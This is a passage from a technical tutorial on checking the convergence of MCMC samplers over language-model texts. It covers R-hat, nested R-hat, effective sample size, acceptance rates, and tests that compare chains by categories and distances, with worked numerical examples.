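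*Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (Vats and Knudson, 2018) relates R-hat thresholds to effective sample size (ESS, covered in the next section). For M converged chains, R-hat is approximately √(1 + M/ESS), where ESS is for all the chains together. An R-hat of 1.1 therefore corresponds to about 5 independent draws per chain, and 1.01 to about 50. The paper also gives an example in which R-hat was 1.0053 but the estimated distribution was still far from the truth. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and trusting R-hat only if each half-chain is equivalent to at least 50 independent draws, or 400 in total for four chains.

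R-hat becomes less sensitive to a single stray chain as the number of chains M grows, because one chain that is off by δ standard deviations makes V equal to δ²/M. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used R-hat on a text sampler of this kind. They applied suffix resampling to TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, with a readability score or the log-probability in place of the reward. They ran 40,000 steps at each of ten reweighting strengths in either direction and discarded all texts from strengths where R-hat was 1.1 or more. Their formula has no square root, so this cut-off corresponds to 1.05 on the usual scale. Their totals imply ten chains per strength, in which case a single stray chain reaches the cut-off only when it is a full standard deviation away from the others. A plot of the ranks in each chain, which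 Vehtari and colleagues recommend alongside R-hat, makes such a chain easier to find.

### Equal rewards, different answers

Suppose that four chains sample solutions to a mathematics problem. Two give the answer 12 in every text and two give 15, and the reward model scores both kinds of solution equally highly. The rewards in all four chains have the same mean and variance, so R-hat on the reward is 1.00 with or without ranks, splitting and folding. Each answer appears in half of the pooled texts only because two of the four chains happened to settle on it, and the target might give 12 a probability of 95 percent.

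The disagreement appears once the answer is coded as 1 for 12 and 0 for 15. The chain means are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so V is 0.33. The indicator never changes within a chain, so W is zero, and dividing by it makes R-hat infinite. If 10 of the 1,000 texts in one chain had the other answer, R-hat would be finite but still about 12. Replacing the values with ranks makes no difference, since it only turns 0 and 1 into two other numbers.

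If every sample from all four chains gives the answer 12, V and W are both zero and R-hat is undefined. In standard computer arithmetic, testing whether an undefined value is above 1.01 returns false, so a script that lists only failures will treat the summary as having passed. The target may give almost all its probability to 12, or all four chains may have started in the same basin, a set of texts that a chain rarely leaves. Suppose no chain ever switches between the two answers. If the base model writes them equally often, all four chains will start and stay on the same answer one time in eight. If it writes one of them 90 percent of the time, this will happen about two times in three.

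Answers with more than two values need either one indicator per common answer or a test for categories. Deonovic and Smith (2017), in *Convergence diagnostics for MCMC draws of a categorical variable*, consider R-hat's normality assumption doubtful for categories and note that it is hard to say what widely spread starting points would mean with only a few possible outcomes. They count how often each chain visits each category and use a chi-squared test to check whether the chains differ by more than chance would produce. The ordinary test assumes independent draws, so it gives too many false alarms for a Markov chain. One of their corrections assumes that each step copies the previous category with probability φ and otherwise draws afresh, and it divides the test statistic by (1+φ)/(1−φ).

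The correction can reverse the conclusion. If one chain gives an answer in 550 of 1,000 texts and another gives it in 500, the uncorrected statistic is 5.0, with a p-value of 0.025. With φ = 0.9, the statistic is divided by 19 and the p-value becomes 0.61, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the chains never change their answer, φ is 1 and the divisor is infinite, so the corrected test is useless and the evidence is the table of counts itself.

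### Which summaries to track

A user can compute R-hat for each parameter of a statistical model, but text has no equivalent fixed set of quantities, because the fiftieth token of one answer has little to do with the fiftieth token of another. The user has to choose summaries instead, such as reward, and can find only the failures that affect them.

Reward is the natural summary to compare first because the chain uses it to accept or reject texts. Comparing it shows which chains' reward is still rising and which chains are stuck at a lower level. When the reward comes from a separate model, the base model's log-probability adds information, because two chains may reach the same reward, one with ordinary prose and the other with strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. For the power distribution, reward and log-probability differ only by a constant factor, so tracking both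 adds nothing. Log-probability also falls with length, so dividing it by the number of tokens helps distinguish unlikely text from long text.

Length is worth tracking because a chain that has moved to long texts revises its early choices less often. Length also exposes runaway repetition, which Dorman and colleagues found when they pushed their model towards hard-to-read stories. Among the most extreme texts were strings that repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave these a high probability. For most texts, harder reading went with slightly lower probability. A chain sampling the repetitive texts and a chain sampling the others could have similar readability scores, and length would not separate them because every text had 100 tokens. A count of repeated tokens, which Dorman and colleagues used to describe these texts, would separate the chains.

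The final answer matters most when the user plans to take a vote. But for suffix resampling, the opening tokens are often a better test of convergence, because only early cuts can change them. In the earlier model extended to n tokens, whether the text starts with b is the pattern that decays most slowly. A user can code the opening as an indicator for each common first phrase, or classify the method announced in the first sentence. Disagreement may be harmless if the chains differ only in whether they start with "First" or "To begin". The chains have still not converged as distributions over texts, but the user may care only about the answers that follow.

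A topic score measures how strongly a text is about a topic, such as economics, using a classifier or the text's similarity to a reference text. It can distinguish basins whose texts have the same reward, length and opening. The result depends on the classifier, and someone has to think of the topic first. If the user chooses economics after noticing that one chain's texts are about it, an independent check requires fresh chains, because the same texts suggested the test. A later section covers methods that compare whole texts and let an algorithm choose the feature.

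### What it costs to check many summaries

Vehtari and colleagues assess each summary separately and do not correct for the number of summaries. The threshold of 1.01 has no fixed false alarm rate, because the random variation in R-hat depends on how much independent information the chains hold. For long, strongly correlated chains, the rate can be calculated from the chi-squared distribution. If four chains have converged and each of their eight halves is worth 50 independent draws (the recommended minimum), the typical R-hat is about 1.01 by Vats and Knudson's formula, so a given summary fails roughly two times in five. If each half is worth 100 draws, a given summary fails about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, a user who tracks twenty unrelated summaries sees at least one failure in 64 percent of runs.

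With 200 draws per half, the false alarm rate drops to about one in 4,000 for a single summary and about one in 200 for all twenty together. Longer chains therefore prevent most false alarms without a stricter threshold for each summary. Reward, length and log-probability also tend to rise and fall together, which makes false alarms less frequent than for unrelated summaries. When one summary out of many is at 1.012, a new set of chains can test that summary alone. The failure will usually recur if it reflects a real difference between basins, but not if it happened by chance. Dropping the summary because it failed would defeat the purpose of the check.

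### Where the chains should start

Widely spread starting points make convergence easier to diagnose but slow down the sampling. *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* describes this trade-off and, for Bayesian models, recommends starting from draws of the prior, which is usually wider than the target distribution. Faria and Smith interpret the base model as the prior, so the usual practice of starting a text chain from a base model sample follows this advice. But a reward may shift a distribution without narrowing it. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation s, multiplying the base distribution by exp(r/β) raises the mean reward by s²/β and leaves the standard deviation at s, so the starting rewards are as spread out as the target's but centred too low.

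How much this matters depends on the size of the shift. *Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) analyses a normal target and a process that drifts smoothly towards it. It proves that agreement between chains implies a small remaining bias only if the variance of the starts is large relative to their initial bias. With s = 1 and β = 0.5, the base-model draws start two standard deviations too low. When the disagreement due to the starts has fallen to 2 percent of the within-chain variance, which is about what an R̂ threshold of 1.01 allows, the mean reward is still 0.28 standard deviations too low. At a threshold of 1.1, it is 0.83 too low. Suffix resampling moves in jumps, so it may not follow these figures, but they show how chains whose rewards rise together can agree while their mean reward is still too low.

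When the target has separate basins, starting a chain in each important basin matters more than starting from a wide range of rewards. If a draw from the base model has a 10 percent chance of landing in a basin, at least one of four chains starts there 34 percent of the time, and at least one of sixteen does so 81 percent of the time. If the chance is one in 1,000, at least one of sixteen chains starts there only 1.6 percent of the time. The slower of the two earlier four-text models gives texts that start with b this one-in-1,000 probability. In that model, four chains of 100 steps all stay among the texts that start with a about four times in five. The chains then miss half the target, and no summary of their texts can reveal it. Base-model draws are therefore spread enough when every basin with a substantial share of the target also has a base probability well above one divided by the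 number of chains, but the user rarely knows in advance whether this is true.

Metropolis–Hastings can start from any text that the target allows, so chains can start from approaches that the base model rarely chooses by itself. To get such texts, a user can ask the same model for a geometric solution and then an algebraic one, translate the prompt, or take responses from a different model. The chain must still use the original prompt for its proposals and rewards so that the target does not change.

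Chains start closer to the target from best-of-n outputs, where the user draws n texts from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the normal example with β = 0.5, the best of 16 draws has an average reward of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 0.54, while the target's mean is 2. Margossian and colleagues note that a better starting approximation keeps the diagnostic reliable if it reduces the squared bias by more than the variance. Here the squared bias falls by a factor of about 70 and the variance by less than 4, so best-of-16 starts easily meet this condition for the reward. But if one kind of answer scores a little higher, the starts may all come from one basin. It is safer to start some chains from plain draws and others from best-of-100 outputs, which have an average reward of 2.5, so that the first group approaches the target's mean from below and the second from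 above. If the two groups meet, the chains are unlikely to have agreed merely because their rewards were all rising together.

Starting a chain from a known good answer, such as a reference solution, can reveal a basin that other chains have missed. The target has such a basin if this chain keeps its answer throughout and no other chain reaches it. This doesn't show how much probability the basin holds, because a chain may stay for a long time in an unimportant basin. Dorman and colleagues instead use annealing, in which a chain starts from a base-model draw and the reweighting grows stronger in stages. Each stage starts where the last one ended, usually closer to its target. The chains follow similar routes to the strongest setting, so their agreement there is less informative than agreement between chains with deliberately different starts.

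Even after long runs, chains can agree on a wrong value. Vehtari and colleagues ran four chains of 400,000 steps on a small statistical model, discarded the first half and kept every 200th draw of the rest. R-hat indicated no problem, yet the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the value given by a better-behaved version of the model. All four chains had failed to explore the same narrow region. Thinning had removed the long stretches without movement that would have revealed the failure, which is a reason to save every step of a text chain, including repeats.

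### Many short chains

Each step of a text chain requires a generation and usually a call to the reward model. Hardware can generate many texts in parallel, but the steps of one chain must run in sequence, so it is often quicker to run hundreds of chains for a few dozen steps each and keep only the last text or the last few. Ordinary R-hat works badly with so few draws per chain. In an epidemiological example in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, five repeated runs with 40 retained draws each gave R-hats from 0.95 to 1.22, although the chains had nearly converged.

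Running more chains reduces this noise, but R-hat remains biased. Margossian and colleagues prove that for positively correlated chains, R-hat cannot fall below √(1 + 1/E), where E is the effective sample size of one chain, even after an infinitely long warmup. The earlier proof example, with a choice between two strategies at token 20 of 1,000, is an extreme case. If each chain keeps ten successive texts, the strategy hardly ever changes among them, so R-hat is about 3.8 even if the chains have fully converged, however many there are.

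The reason is that two kinds of variation make the chain means differ. One is the lasting influence of the starting text, which Margossian and colleagues call nonstationary variance. The other comes from the random steps and remains after convergence; they call it persistent variance. Only the first shows that the warmup was too short. To separate them, they run K groups of M chains each. All chains in a group start from the same text but use different random numbers. Averaging within a group leaves the effect of the start unchanged and divides the persistent variance by M. Nested R-hat then compares the groups:

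nested R-hat = √(1 + variance of the group means / average variance within a group)

If each chain contributes only its last text, this approaches √(1 + 1/M + D) as the number of groups grows, where D is the nonstationary variance divided by the persistent variance. A user who can tolerate D up to τ therefore uses the threshold √(1 + 1/M + τ).

In the proof example, with the strategy coded as 0 or 1 and M = 128, nested R-hat falls as follows:

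| Steps | TV from the target, at least | Nested R-hat with very many groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 1.74 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.013 |
| 200 | 0.009 | 1.0041 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.0039 |

Each chain supplies one text in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from forgetting the start.

Margossian and colleagues suggest τ = 0.0001 for estimates accurate to about two digits. In the proof example, D reaches this value after 228 steps. Their main experiments used 2,048 chains in 16 groups of 128, which gives a threshold of about 1.004. On five of six statistical targets, errors were close to what converged chains would produce, though sometimes larger, when nested R-hat was below this threshold. The sixth target had two well-separated modes, and nested R-hat stayed high because the chains never mixed between them. A single measurement with 16 groups is noisy. After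 convergence, the ratio under the square root has a standard deviation of about 0.003, thirty times the chosen τ. Margossian and colleagues suggest averaging the statistic over several successive steps to reduce the noise.

For a total of 2,048 chains, they recommend between 8 and 256 groups. Two groups may agree by chance early on, while 1,024 groups of two chains leave too much persistent variance in each group mean. With text, the number of groups also limits how many basins the starts can cover. Sixteen starting texts miss a basin with a base probability of 10 percent almost one time in five, no matter how many chains share each start. A user who can run only 64 chains, in 8 groups of 8, will reliably detect the influence of the start only when it is strong, which for a summary split evenly between 0 and 1 means a TV of roughly 0.17 or more.

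Comparing the groups also gives a lower bound on distance to the target without Z. After n steps, the share of a group's texts with a given answer estimates the probability of that answer for a chain from that start. If the probability is 90 percent from one start and 50 percent from another, the TV distance between the two distributions is at least 0.4, so at least one of them must be 0.2 or more from the target. Equal shares give no upper limit on the distance, because both groups could be equally far from the target.

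## How many independent texts is a run worth?

Chains can have similar average rewards and still estimate the average imprecisely if successive texts in each chain are strongly correlated. The effective sample size (ESS) measures this loss of precision for one summary function at a time.

### From autocorrelation to a standard error

The autocorrelation at lag t, written ρ_t, is the correlation between a summary's value at one step of a converged chain and its value t steps later. It is 1 at lag 0 and fades towards 0 as the chain forgets where it was. The variance of an average over N steps depends on the covariances of all pairs of steps. Each step pairs once with itself and, away from the ends of the run, with two others at every lag. For a long run, this gives

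variance of the average = σ²·τ/N, with τ = 1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + ρ_3 + …)

where σ² is the variance of the summary under the target. The quantity τ is the integrated autocorrelation time, the number of steps that are worth one independent draw. The ESS is N/τ, and the Monte Carlo standard error, the typical random error of the average, is σ/√ESS.

Suppose the autocorrelation of the reward is 0.9 at lag 1 and 0.81 at lag 2, and keeps falling by 10% at each step. These values add up to 9, so τ is 19 and 1,024 draws are worth about 54 independent ones. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its average is 0.14, compared with 0.03 for 1,024 independent draws.

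Some fields define τ as half this figure. *Global Analysis of Nuclear Parton Distribution Functions using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2026) divides N by 2τ, so under its definition the same chain would have a τ of 9.5 and the same ESS of 54. The ESS can exceed the number of steps if the summary tends to switch sides of its mean from one step to the next. In the first section's example of two texts with target probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the autocorrelation at lag 1 is −0.25, τ is 0.6, and 1,000 steps are worth 1,667 independent draws.

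### Where to cut off the sum

The formula for τ has infinitely many terms, and a finite run gives only noisy estimates of them. In the example with 1,024 draws, the noise in each estimate is about 0.1, which is larger than the true autocorrelation from lag 22 onwards. Adding up the estimates at every available lag does not work, because deviations from the sample mean sum to zero. With the usual estimator, the estimated autocorrelations from lag 1 to the end therefore always add up to exactly −½, which would make τ zero and the ESS infinite.

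Vehtari and colleagues use a rule that Charles Geyer published in 1992. It adds the autocorrelation estimates in pairs (lags 0 and 1, lags 2 and 3, and so on) and stops before the first pair with a negative sum. Under detailed balance, every autocorrelation is a weighted sum of powers of the transition matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue λ contributes λ^(2k)·(1+λ) to the pair at lags 2k and 2k+1. This cannot be negative, so a negative estimated sum must be noise. The true sums also shrink steadily as the lag grows, so a stricter version of the rule lowers any estimated sum that exceeds the one before it. *BAT.jl* (2020), a statistics package, uses the stricter version by default. *A Comparison of Methods for Computing Autocorrelation Time* (2010) reports no distinguishable difference in how the versions behave. The justification fails for a chain without detailed balance, such as the uncorrected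 masked-model sampler of the second section.

*Involutive MCMC* (2020) avoids Geyer's rule because the simplest version of the rule does not converge to the right value in some cases. It uses batch means instead, a method that divides a run of n draws into n^(1/3) blocks of n^(2/3) draws and compares the variance of the block averages with that of single draws. A run of 1,024 draws gives ten blocks of about 100. In the example, the block averages have a variance of about 0.17 and single draws have a variance of 1, so the estimate of τ is 0.17 × 100 = 17. This is slightly too low because neighbouring blocks are still correlated. With only ten blocks, the estimate can also easily be off by half.

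### One chain, many effective sample sizes

ESS is defined for each summary, not for the chain as a whole. In the faster four-text model of the second section, 1,024 steps are worth about 55 independent draws for estimating how often a text starts with b, but about 540 for estimating how often the text is ab. This is because the chain easily enters and leaves ab while staying among the texts that start with a, but seldom crosses to those that start with b.

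For a chain with detailed balance, the τ of any summary is at most (1+λ)/(1−λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue below 1. This bound is 18.8 in the faster four-text model and about 2,000 in the slower one. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) tries to estimate the largest possible τ rather than the τ of one chosen summary. Its method searches combinations of basis functions, so anyone applying it to text would still have to supply functions that capture the slow changes.

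ESS also depends on the scale used to compute it. Vehtari and colleagues compute ESS on ranks to diagnose problems, but calculating the standard error of an average reward requires the ESS of the reward itself. For questions about extremes, they recommend coding each draw as 1 if it falls below the 5 percent quantile and 0 otherwise, doing the same for the 95 percent quantile, and reporting the smaller of the two ESS values.

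All of this assumes that the chains have converged. ESS describes random error around the chain's average and leaves out bias, as *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* points out. In the previous section's example, chains pass the R-hat threshold of 1.01 while their mean reward is still 0.28 standard deviations too low. With an ESS of 400, the standard error is 0.05 standard deviations, so the true mean is more than five standard errors above the estimate.

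A chain stuck in one basin often has a particularly high ESS, because it moves freely among the few texts it can reach. Suppose four chains of 1,000 steps each produce independent draws within their basins, and two have means five within-chain standard deviations above those of the other two. Each chain has an ESS of about 1,000, and some software adds these up to get 4,000. The method of Vehtari and colleagues also counts the disagreement between chains as correlation. If the chains are not split, the estimated autocorrelation is 0.89 at every lag, so τ is nearly 1,800 and the total ESS is about 2, the number of basins the chains found.

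If all four chains had started in the same basin, their method would also have given about 4,000. The problem may become visible if a chain escapes later. ESS should grow in proportion to the number of steps, so Vehtari and colleagues recommend plotting it against run length. If it levels off or falls, the chain has probably reached a region it had not visited before.

### What suffix resampling does to each token

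Faria and Smith remark that the beginning shared by successive texts limits how fast QAlign explores, and they identify this with its effective sample size. The figures below show how severe the limit is. They are derived from the proposal rule, not measured on a running sampler.

In a text of N tokens with a uniformly chosen cut, the sampler rewrites token k whenever the cut falls at or before k, which happens in a share k/N of proposals. To obtain a τ from this, suppose that all texts have the same length, that the chain accepts every proposal, and that each rewrite draws token k from its target distribution independently of the other tokens. The token then keeps its old value with probability 1−k/N per step and otherwise starts afresh. Its autocorrelation at lag t is (1−k/N)^t, which gives τ = 2N/k − 1. For 500 tokens and 1,024 steps, the length of QAlign's runs in its general alignment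 experiments, the results are:

| Token | Share of proposals that rewrite it | Rewrites in 1,024 steps | τ | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2 | 999 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2% | 20 | 99 | 10 |
| 50 | 10% | 102 | 19 | 54 |
| 250 | 50% | 512 | 3 | 341 |
| 500 | 100% | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

The sampler proposes a new first token only about twice in the whole run, and in 13 percent of runs it never does. The formula N/τ is only approximate when the run is about as long as τ. The exact variance gives an ESS of 1.8 for the first token, which is still very small.

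Real text departs from these assumptions, mostly in ways that lower the ESS. The chain rejects some rewrites, and if it rejects half of them at every position, the ESS of the last token drops from 1,024 to 341. A new ending may also resemble the old one. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly rewrote solutions to mathematics problems from selected cut points and found that two versions of an ending differed, on average, by an edit distance of only 22 to 29 percent of their length. The ending also depends on the opening, so rewrites may keep reaching the same conclusion until the plan changes. Choosing the cut points less uniformly, as Zhou and colleagues do, changes the first column of figures and everything calculated from it.

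The table shows how a run can seem to estimate the mean reward precisely but contain almost no information about the plan. Suppose that 99 percent of the reward's variance comes from the last few tokens, for instance from how clearly they state the result, and 1 percent from a plan that the first token determines. The reward's autocorrelation is then close to 0.01 from lag 1 onwards and decays very slowly. Autocorrelation estimates have noise of about 0.03, so Geyer's rule will usually cut off the sum of autocorrelations almost at once, giving an ESS near 1,000. The corresponding standard error is 0.03 standard deviations, but the true one is 0.08 because the run has visited only one or two plans. R-hat for the reward would be about 1.003, which is below 1.01. The user can detect this failure only by also tracking an indicator for the plan.

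The plan may matter much more for a vote than the reward's ESS suggests. If the leading answer has a probability of 55 percent, 1,024 independent texts would estimate its share with a standard error of 1.6 points. If the answer depends entirely on the first token, the run's estimate has a standard error of 37 points.

Karan and Du use a different schedule for the power distribution. They build the text in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten proposals after each new block, each with a cut chosen uniformly from the text so far. A response that fills the maximum of 3,072 tokens gets 160 proposals. On average, 10/192 + 10/384 + … + 10/3,072, or 0.18, of these include the first token, compared with 0.05 if all 160 were made on the finished text. Even with this increase, in about 84 percent of such runs no proposal includes the first token, so it remains the one that low-temperature sampling drew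 at the start.

### What the acceptance rate measures

The acceptance rate is the share of proposals that the chain accepts. It is easy to record, but it does not measure how much each accepted proposal changes the text. The table above assumes an acceptance rate of 100 percent, and the opening still has an ESS near 1.

A high acceptance rate also doesn't guarantee many independent texts when a sampler changes one token at a time. If the sampler redraws a token from its exact distribution given all the others, the chain accepts every proposal, as Du and colleagues note, but each step changes at most one token and may redraw the old one. Du and colleagues exclude the current token from their proposals because redrawing it wastes computation. If the sampler instead proposes from a crude gradient approximation to the same distribution, spread over the whole vocabulary, the acceptance rate is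 near zero.

In *Training-Free Generation of Protein Sequences from Small Family Alignments via Stochastic Attention* (2026), a protein-sequence sampler accepted 99.6 to 99.8 percent of proposals at a very small step size, but 3,000 draws per chain gave an ESS of only about 35 for the energy, the summary tracked there. The paper multiplies this by 30 chains to get about 1,050 independent draws, which is valid only if the chains agree.

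A sampler can have a low acceptance rate because its moves are large, and still work well. Suppose it always rewrites the whole 500-token text and the chain accepts a tenth of the proposals, whatever the current text is. Every acceptance replaces the opening as well as the ending, so τ is 19 for every summary and 1,024 steps are worth 54 independent draws. For the opening, the same number of uniform cuts with full acceptance was worth only 1. Whole-text proposals generate about twice as many tokens per step, but even 512 of them, which use about as many tokens as the 1,024 uniform cuts, are worth 27 draws. In reality, the chain would stay longest at texts with a high reward, which lowers these draw counts. *Field-level inference in cosmology* recommends comparing samplers by ESS per function evaluation, and the natural equivalents for text are ESS per generated token or per call to the reward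 model.

For suffix resampling, it helps to record the acceptance rate by cut position. A chain with an overall rate of 50 percent may accept half of all rewrites at every position, or it may accept 90 percent of those that start in the second half of the text and 10 percent of those that start in the first half. In the second case, the overall plan of the text changes much more slowly.

Theory gives optimal acceptance rates for some continuous samplers, the best known being 23.4 percent for random-walk Metropolis and 57.4 percent for methods that use gradients. These rates come from a trade-off in a single step size. Longer steps move the chain further, but it accepts fewer of them. *Optimal design of the Barker proposal and other locally-balanced Metropolis-Hastings algorithms* (2022) multiplies the squared step size by the acceptance rate and finds that the product is largest when the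 acceptance rate is 57.4 percent, whatever the value of the constant that describes the target.

The same two optimal acceptance rates occur in discrete spaces, 23.4 percent for random flips and 57.4 percent for flips that use information about the target. *Optimal Scaling for Locally Balanced Proposals in Discrete Spaces* (Sun, Dai and Schuurmans, 2022) studied samplers that flip R sites at once, on targets made up of many independent binary sites. It measured efficiency as R times the acceptance rate, which is the average number of sites changed per step. For random flips, the acceptance rate is 2Φ(−λ√R/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function and λ here depends on how far the sites are from being evenly split. With λ = 0.5, a proposal to flip 5 sites is accepted 58 percent of the time and changes 2.9 sites per step on average. Flipping 23 sites is accepted 23 percent of the time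 and changes 5.3, while flipping 60 is accepted 5 percent of the time and changes 3.2. Experiments on several targets with dependent sites, including Ising models, agreed with the theory.

Suffix resampling doesn't fit this scheme, because its cut position is random, which leaves no number of flips to tune, and the tokens of a text depend strongly on one another. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of progress, since rewording a hundred tokens may leave the answer unchanged, while changing one early word may lead to a different proof. Users adjust β instead, as Faria and Smith did to reach an acceptance rate of about 50 percent for QAlign, but this changes the target itself. Raising β until the chain accepts more proposals gives an easier target, and the acceptance rate does not show whether the chain samples that target well.

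### Another quantity with the same name

Importance sampling draws independent texts from the base model and gives each a weight w = exp(r/β). Its effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how uneven the weights are, not correlation between steps. If 990 texts have weight 1 and ten have weight 100, it is about 39. The formula also applies to samplers that weight and resample a population of partial texts, such as *Power-SMC* (2026). It is useless for a Metropolis–Hastings chain because the draws all have equal weight, so it would always return the number of steps. It also can't detect an important group of texts that the draws missed. In the first section's example, where a rare group has most of the target's probability, a thousand base-model draws that miss the group all have weight 1, and the formula gives 1,000, the maximum.

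### Setting the length of a run

A run needs an ESS of σ²/s² to reach a standard error of s, which takes τσ²/s² steps after burn-in. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the target standard error for its average is 0.05, the ESS must be 400. With τ = 19, that takes 7,600 steps, and halving the standard error takes four times as many. In a vote where the leading answer has a probability of 55 percent, that probability is two standard errors above one half when the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Reaching that standard error takes an ESS of 396, or about 7,500 steps if the answer has a τ of 19. If the answer depends on the first of 500 tokens, the run needs almost 400,000 steps.

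The user has to estimate σ and τ from a pilot run many times longer than τ, and should plan for the summary with the largest τ among those that matter to the result. In the example with τ = 19, keeping only every 19th text reduces the run's worth from 54 independent draws to about 41, because the 54 texts that remain are still slightly correlated.

How small s should be depends on the purpose. In the epidemiological example from the previous section, 40 draws had an ESS of about 20 and led to the same medical conclusion about recovery time as 4,000 draws. *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, the source of that example, also cites David MacKay's view that a dozen independent draws can be enough. With twelve, the standard error is only 0.29 of the quantity's standard deviation. Confirming that a run has reached this precision takes more draws, because estimates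 of ESS are noisy. The same paper gives a measured ESS of 100 as the minimum for trusting these estimates, while Vehtari and colleagues recommend a total of 400 for four chains.

A user can split the required steps among several chains if each chain is much longer than τ. Shorter chains add bias that the standard error does not include. Under the table's assumptions, if the user discards no texts, 43 percent of the texts in a 1,024-step chain still have the first token of the starting text. Suppose this token determines which of two plans a text follows, and the first plan has a probability of 20 percent under the base model and 60 percent under the target. Averaging over 400 such chains then gives the first plan a share of about 43 percent, with a standard error of 2 points, instead of the correct 60 percent.

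## Can whole texts be compared, rather than single numbers?

R-hat and ESS both start from a number the user computes from each text, so they miss any difference between chains that does not affect that number. Comparing the texts themselves would avoid this, but texts have no mean or variance to put into the formulas. Counting how often each text occurs, as Du and colleagues did with their 32 texts, does not work at full size because a long run almost never produces the same text twice, except when the chain rejects a proposal and repeats its current text. If two chains of 1,000 texts have none in common, the TV between their observed frequencies is 1, whether or not they have converged.

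Biologists met this problem earlier in Bayesian phylogenetics, which uses MCMC to sample evolutionary trees that could explain a set of DNA sequences. Fifty species allow about 3·10^74 trees, even without specifying which branch is the oldest. In *Bayesian credible sets for phylogenetic tree topologies with applications to coverage analysis*, Klawitter and Drummond (2026) consider it inadequate to count how often each tree appears when many appear only once. They instead use a simpler distribution to estimate a tree's probability from its parts.

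Like R-hat, the methods below compare chains only with one another, not with the target, so chains that share a coding error or miss the same basin can pass all of them.

### Counting parts and groups

Each branch of an evolutionary tree divides the species into two sets, a division phylogeneticists call a split. Together the splits determine the tree, but the same split can occur in many different trees, so its frequency is informative even if no tree occurs twice. The usual statistic is the standard deviation of each split's frequency across chains, averaged over all splits. *Multi-gene phylogeny and morphological study reveal three new species of Ophiostoma*, a study of fungi on South Korean oaks, reports an average of 0.010 and takes this, together with R-hats close to 1, as strong evidence of convergence.

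The average can be small even when two chains completely disagree about a split. If they match exactly on 99 of 100 splits, and the last split has a frequency of 1 in one chain and 0 in the other, the average is only 0.005. Magee, Karcher and colleagues (2021), in *How trustworthy is your tree?*, therefore also report the maximum. They calculate a confidence interval for each difference between two chains, to distinguish real disagreement from noise due to short runs. In four runs on one group of geckos, only one of the six pairs of chains agreed on every split. Some of the disagreements may be due to chance, because a 95 percent interval misses the true value one time in twenty and each tree contains many splits.

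In text, the closest counterparts to splits are a text's beginnings (its first token, its first two tokens, and so on). Together they determine the text, and a user can compare how often each common beginning occurs across chains. If the frequencies agree, the chains divide their time similarly among the common beginnings. But nearly every beginning longer than a few tokens is unique, so the comparison does not extend to the rest of the text.

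The user can also group texts by final answer, by topic, or by clusters found by an algorithm, and apply Deonovic and Smith's chi-squared test, which corrects for autocorrelation. In their simulations, the test had little power with 100 or fewer draws per chain. Suppose the leading answer appears in 50 percent of one chain's 100 texts and 90 percent of another's. If each step has a 0.9 chance of copying the previous answer, as in the earlier example, the correction reduces the statistic from 38 to 2.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Deonovic and Smith describe the error in short runs as conservative because it would lead the user to take more draws. Low power has the opposite effect, because chains that differ can pass the test.

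Their second test compares how often each chain moves from one group to another. If the groups themselves formed a Markov chain, every run of the same sampler would have the same transition probabilities from the first step, whether or not it had converged. A real difference between runs means that some group mixes texts that behave differently, such as two proofs of the same answer where the chain leaves one easily and the other hardly ever. The test could therefore reveal separate basins inside a group. But its p-value assumes that the groups form a Markov chain, so it is only a rough guide here.

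If a clustering algorithm forms clusters from the chains' own texts, it may group texts that merely share a beginning, and each cluster may then come from a single chain. Defining the clusters on separate texts first is safer. Even if the chains have similar shares of their texts in each cluster, the texts within a cluster may still differ from chain to chain.

### Turning distances into a trace

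Duttweiler, Klus and colleagues (2024), in *The Traceplot Thickens*, offer a method for any kind of state. The user chooses a distance between states and a rule that uses this distance to assign a number to every sampled state. Each chain becomes a sequence of numbers, which the user can plot and check with R-hat and ESS.

The simpler of their two rules replaces each state with its distance from one reference state. Lanfear, Hua and Warren (2016) developed it for trees in *Estimating the Effective Sample Size of Tree Topologies from Bayesian Phylogenetic Analyses*. It takes little compute, but different states can get the same number. If the reference text is an algebraic proof, one chain of geometric proofs and another of proofs by induction may both stay about 0.8 away from it, and R-hat will be close to 1 even though the chains contain different kinds of proof.

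The second rule starts at a random sampled state, moves repeatedly to the nearest unvisited state, and then returns to the start. It cuts this loop into a line at the point that minimizes the chains' total movement along the line. Each state's number is its distance along the line from the cut. Suppose the line visits four texts A, B, C and D, with distances of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 between neighbours. Their numbers are 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If one long chain alternates between A and B and another between C and D, R-hat is about 11.

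Duttweiler and colleagues tried the method on four simulated problems, none of which involved text. On a distribution with two peaks, the method used ordinary distance and gave almost the same results as the standard diagnostics. The second problem was a network of 15 variables with 210 possible arrows between them. A plot of one arrow's presence or absence revealed little, but a trace based on the number of differing arrows showed long periods without movement and one of five chains in a different region.

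The third problem had three narrow peaks, at −3, 0 and 3, and a sampler that jumped easily between the outer two but rarely reached the middle one. The middle peak holds a third of the target's probability but received only a seventh of the draws. Standard R-hat was 1.01 and the ESS was 6,237, while the new trace gave an R-hat of 2.84 and an ESS of 985. Folding, described in the section on R-hat, would probably have caught this failure too, because six of the seven chains were about 3 away from the pooled median and the seventh was very close to it, which gives a folded R-hat of roughly 1.3. The last problem, a clustering model, had an R-hat of 1.01 on the new trace, although chains in the plot seemed to get stuck at times.

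### What a distance leaves out

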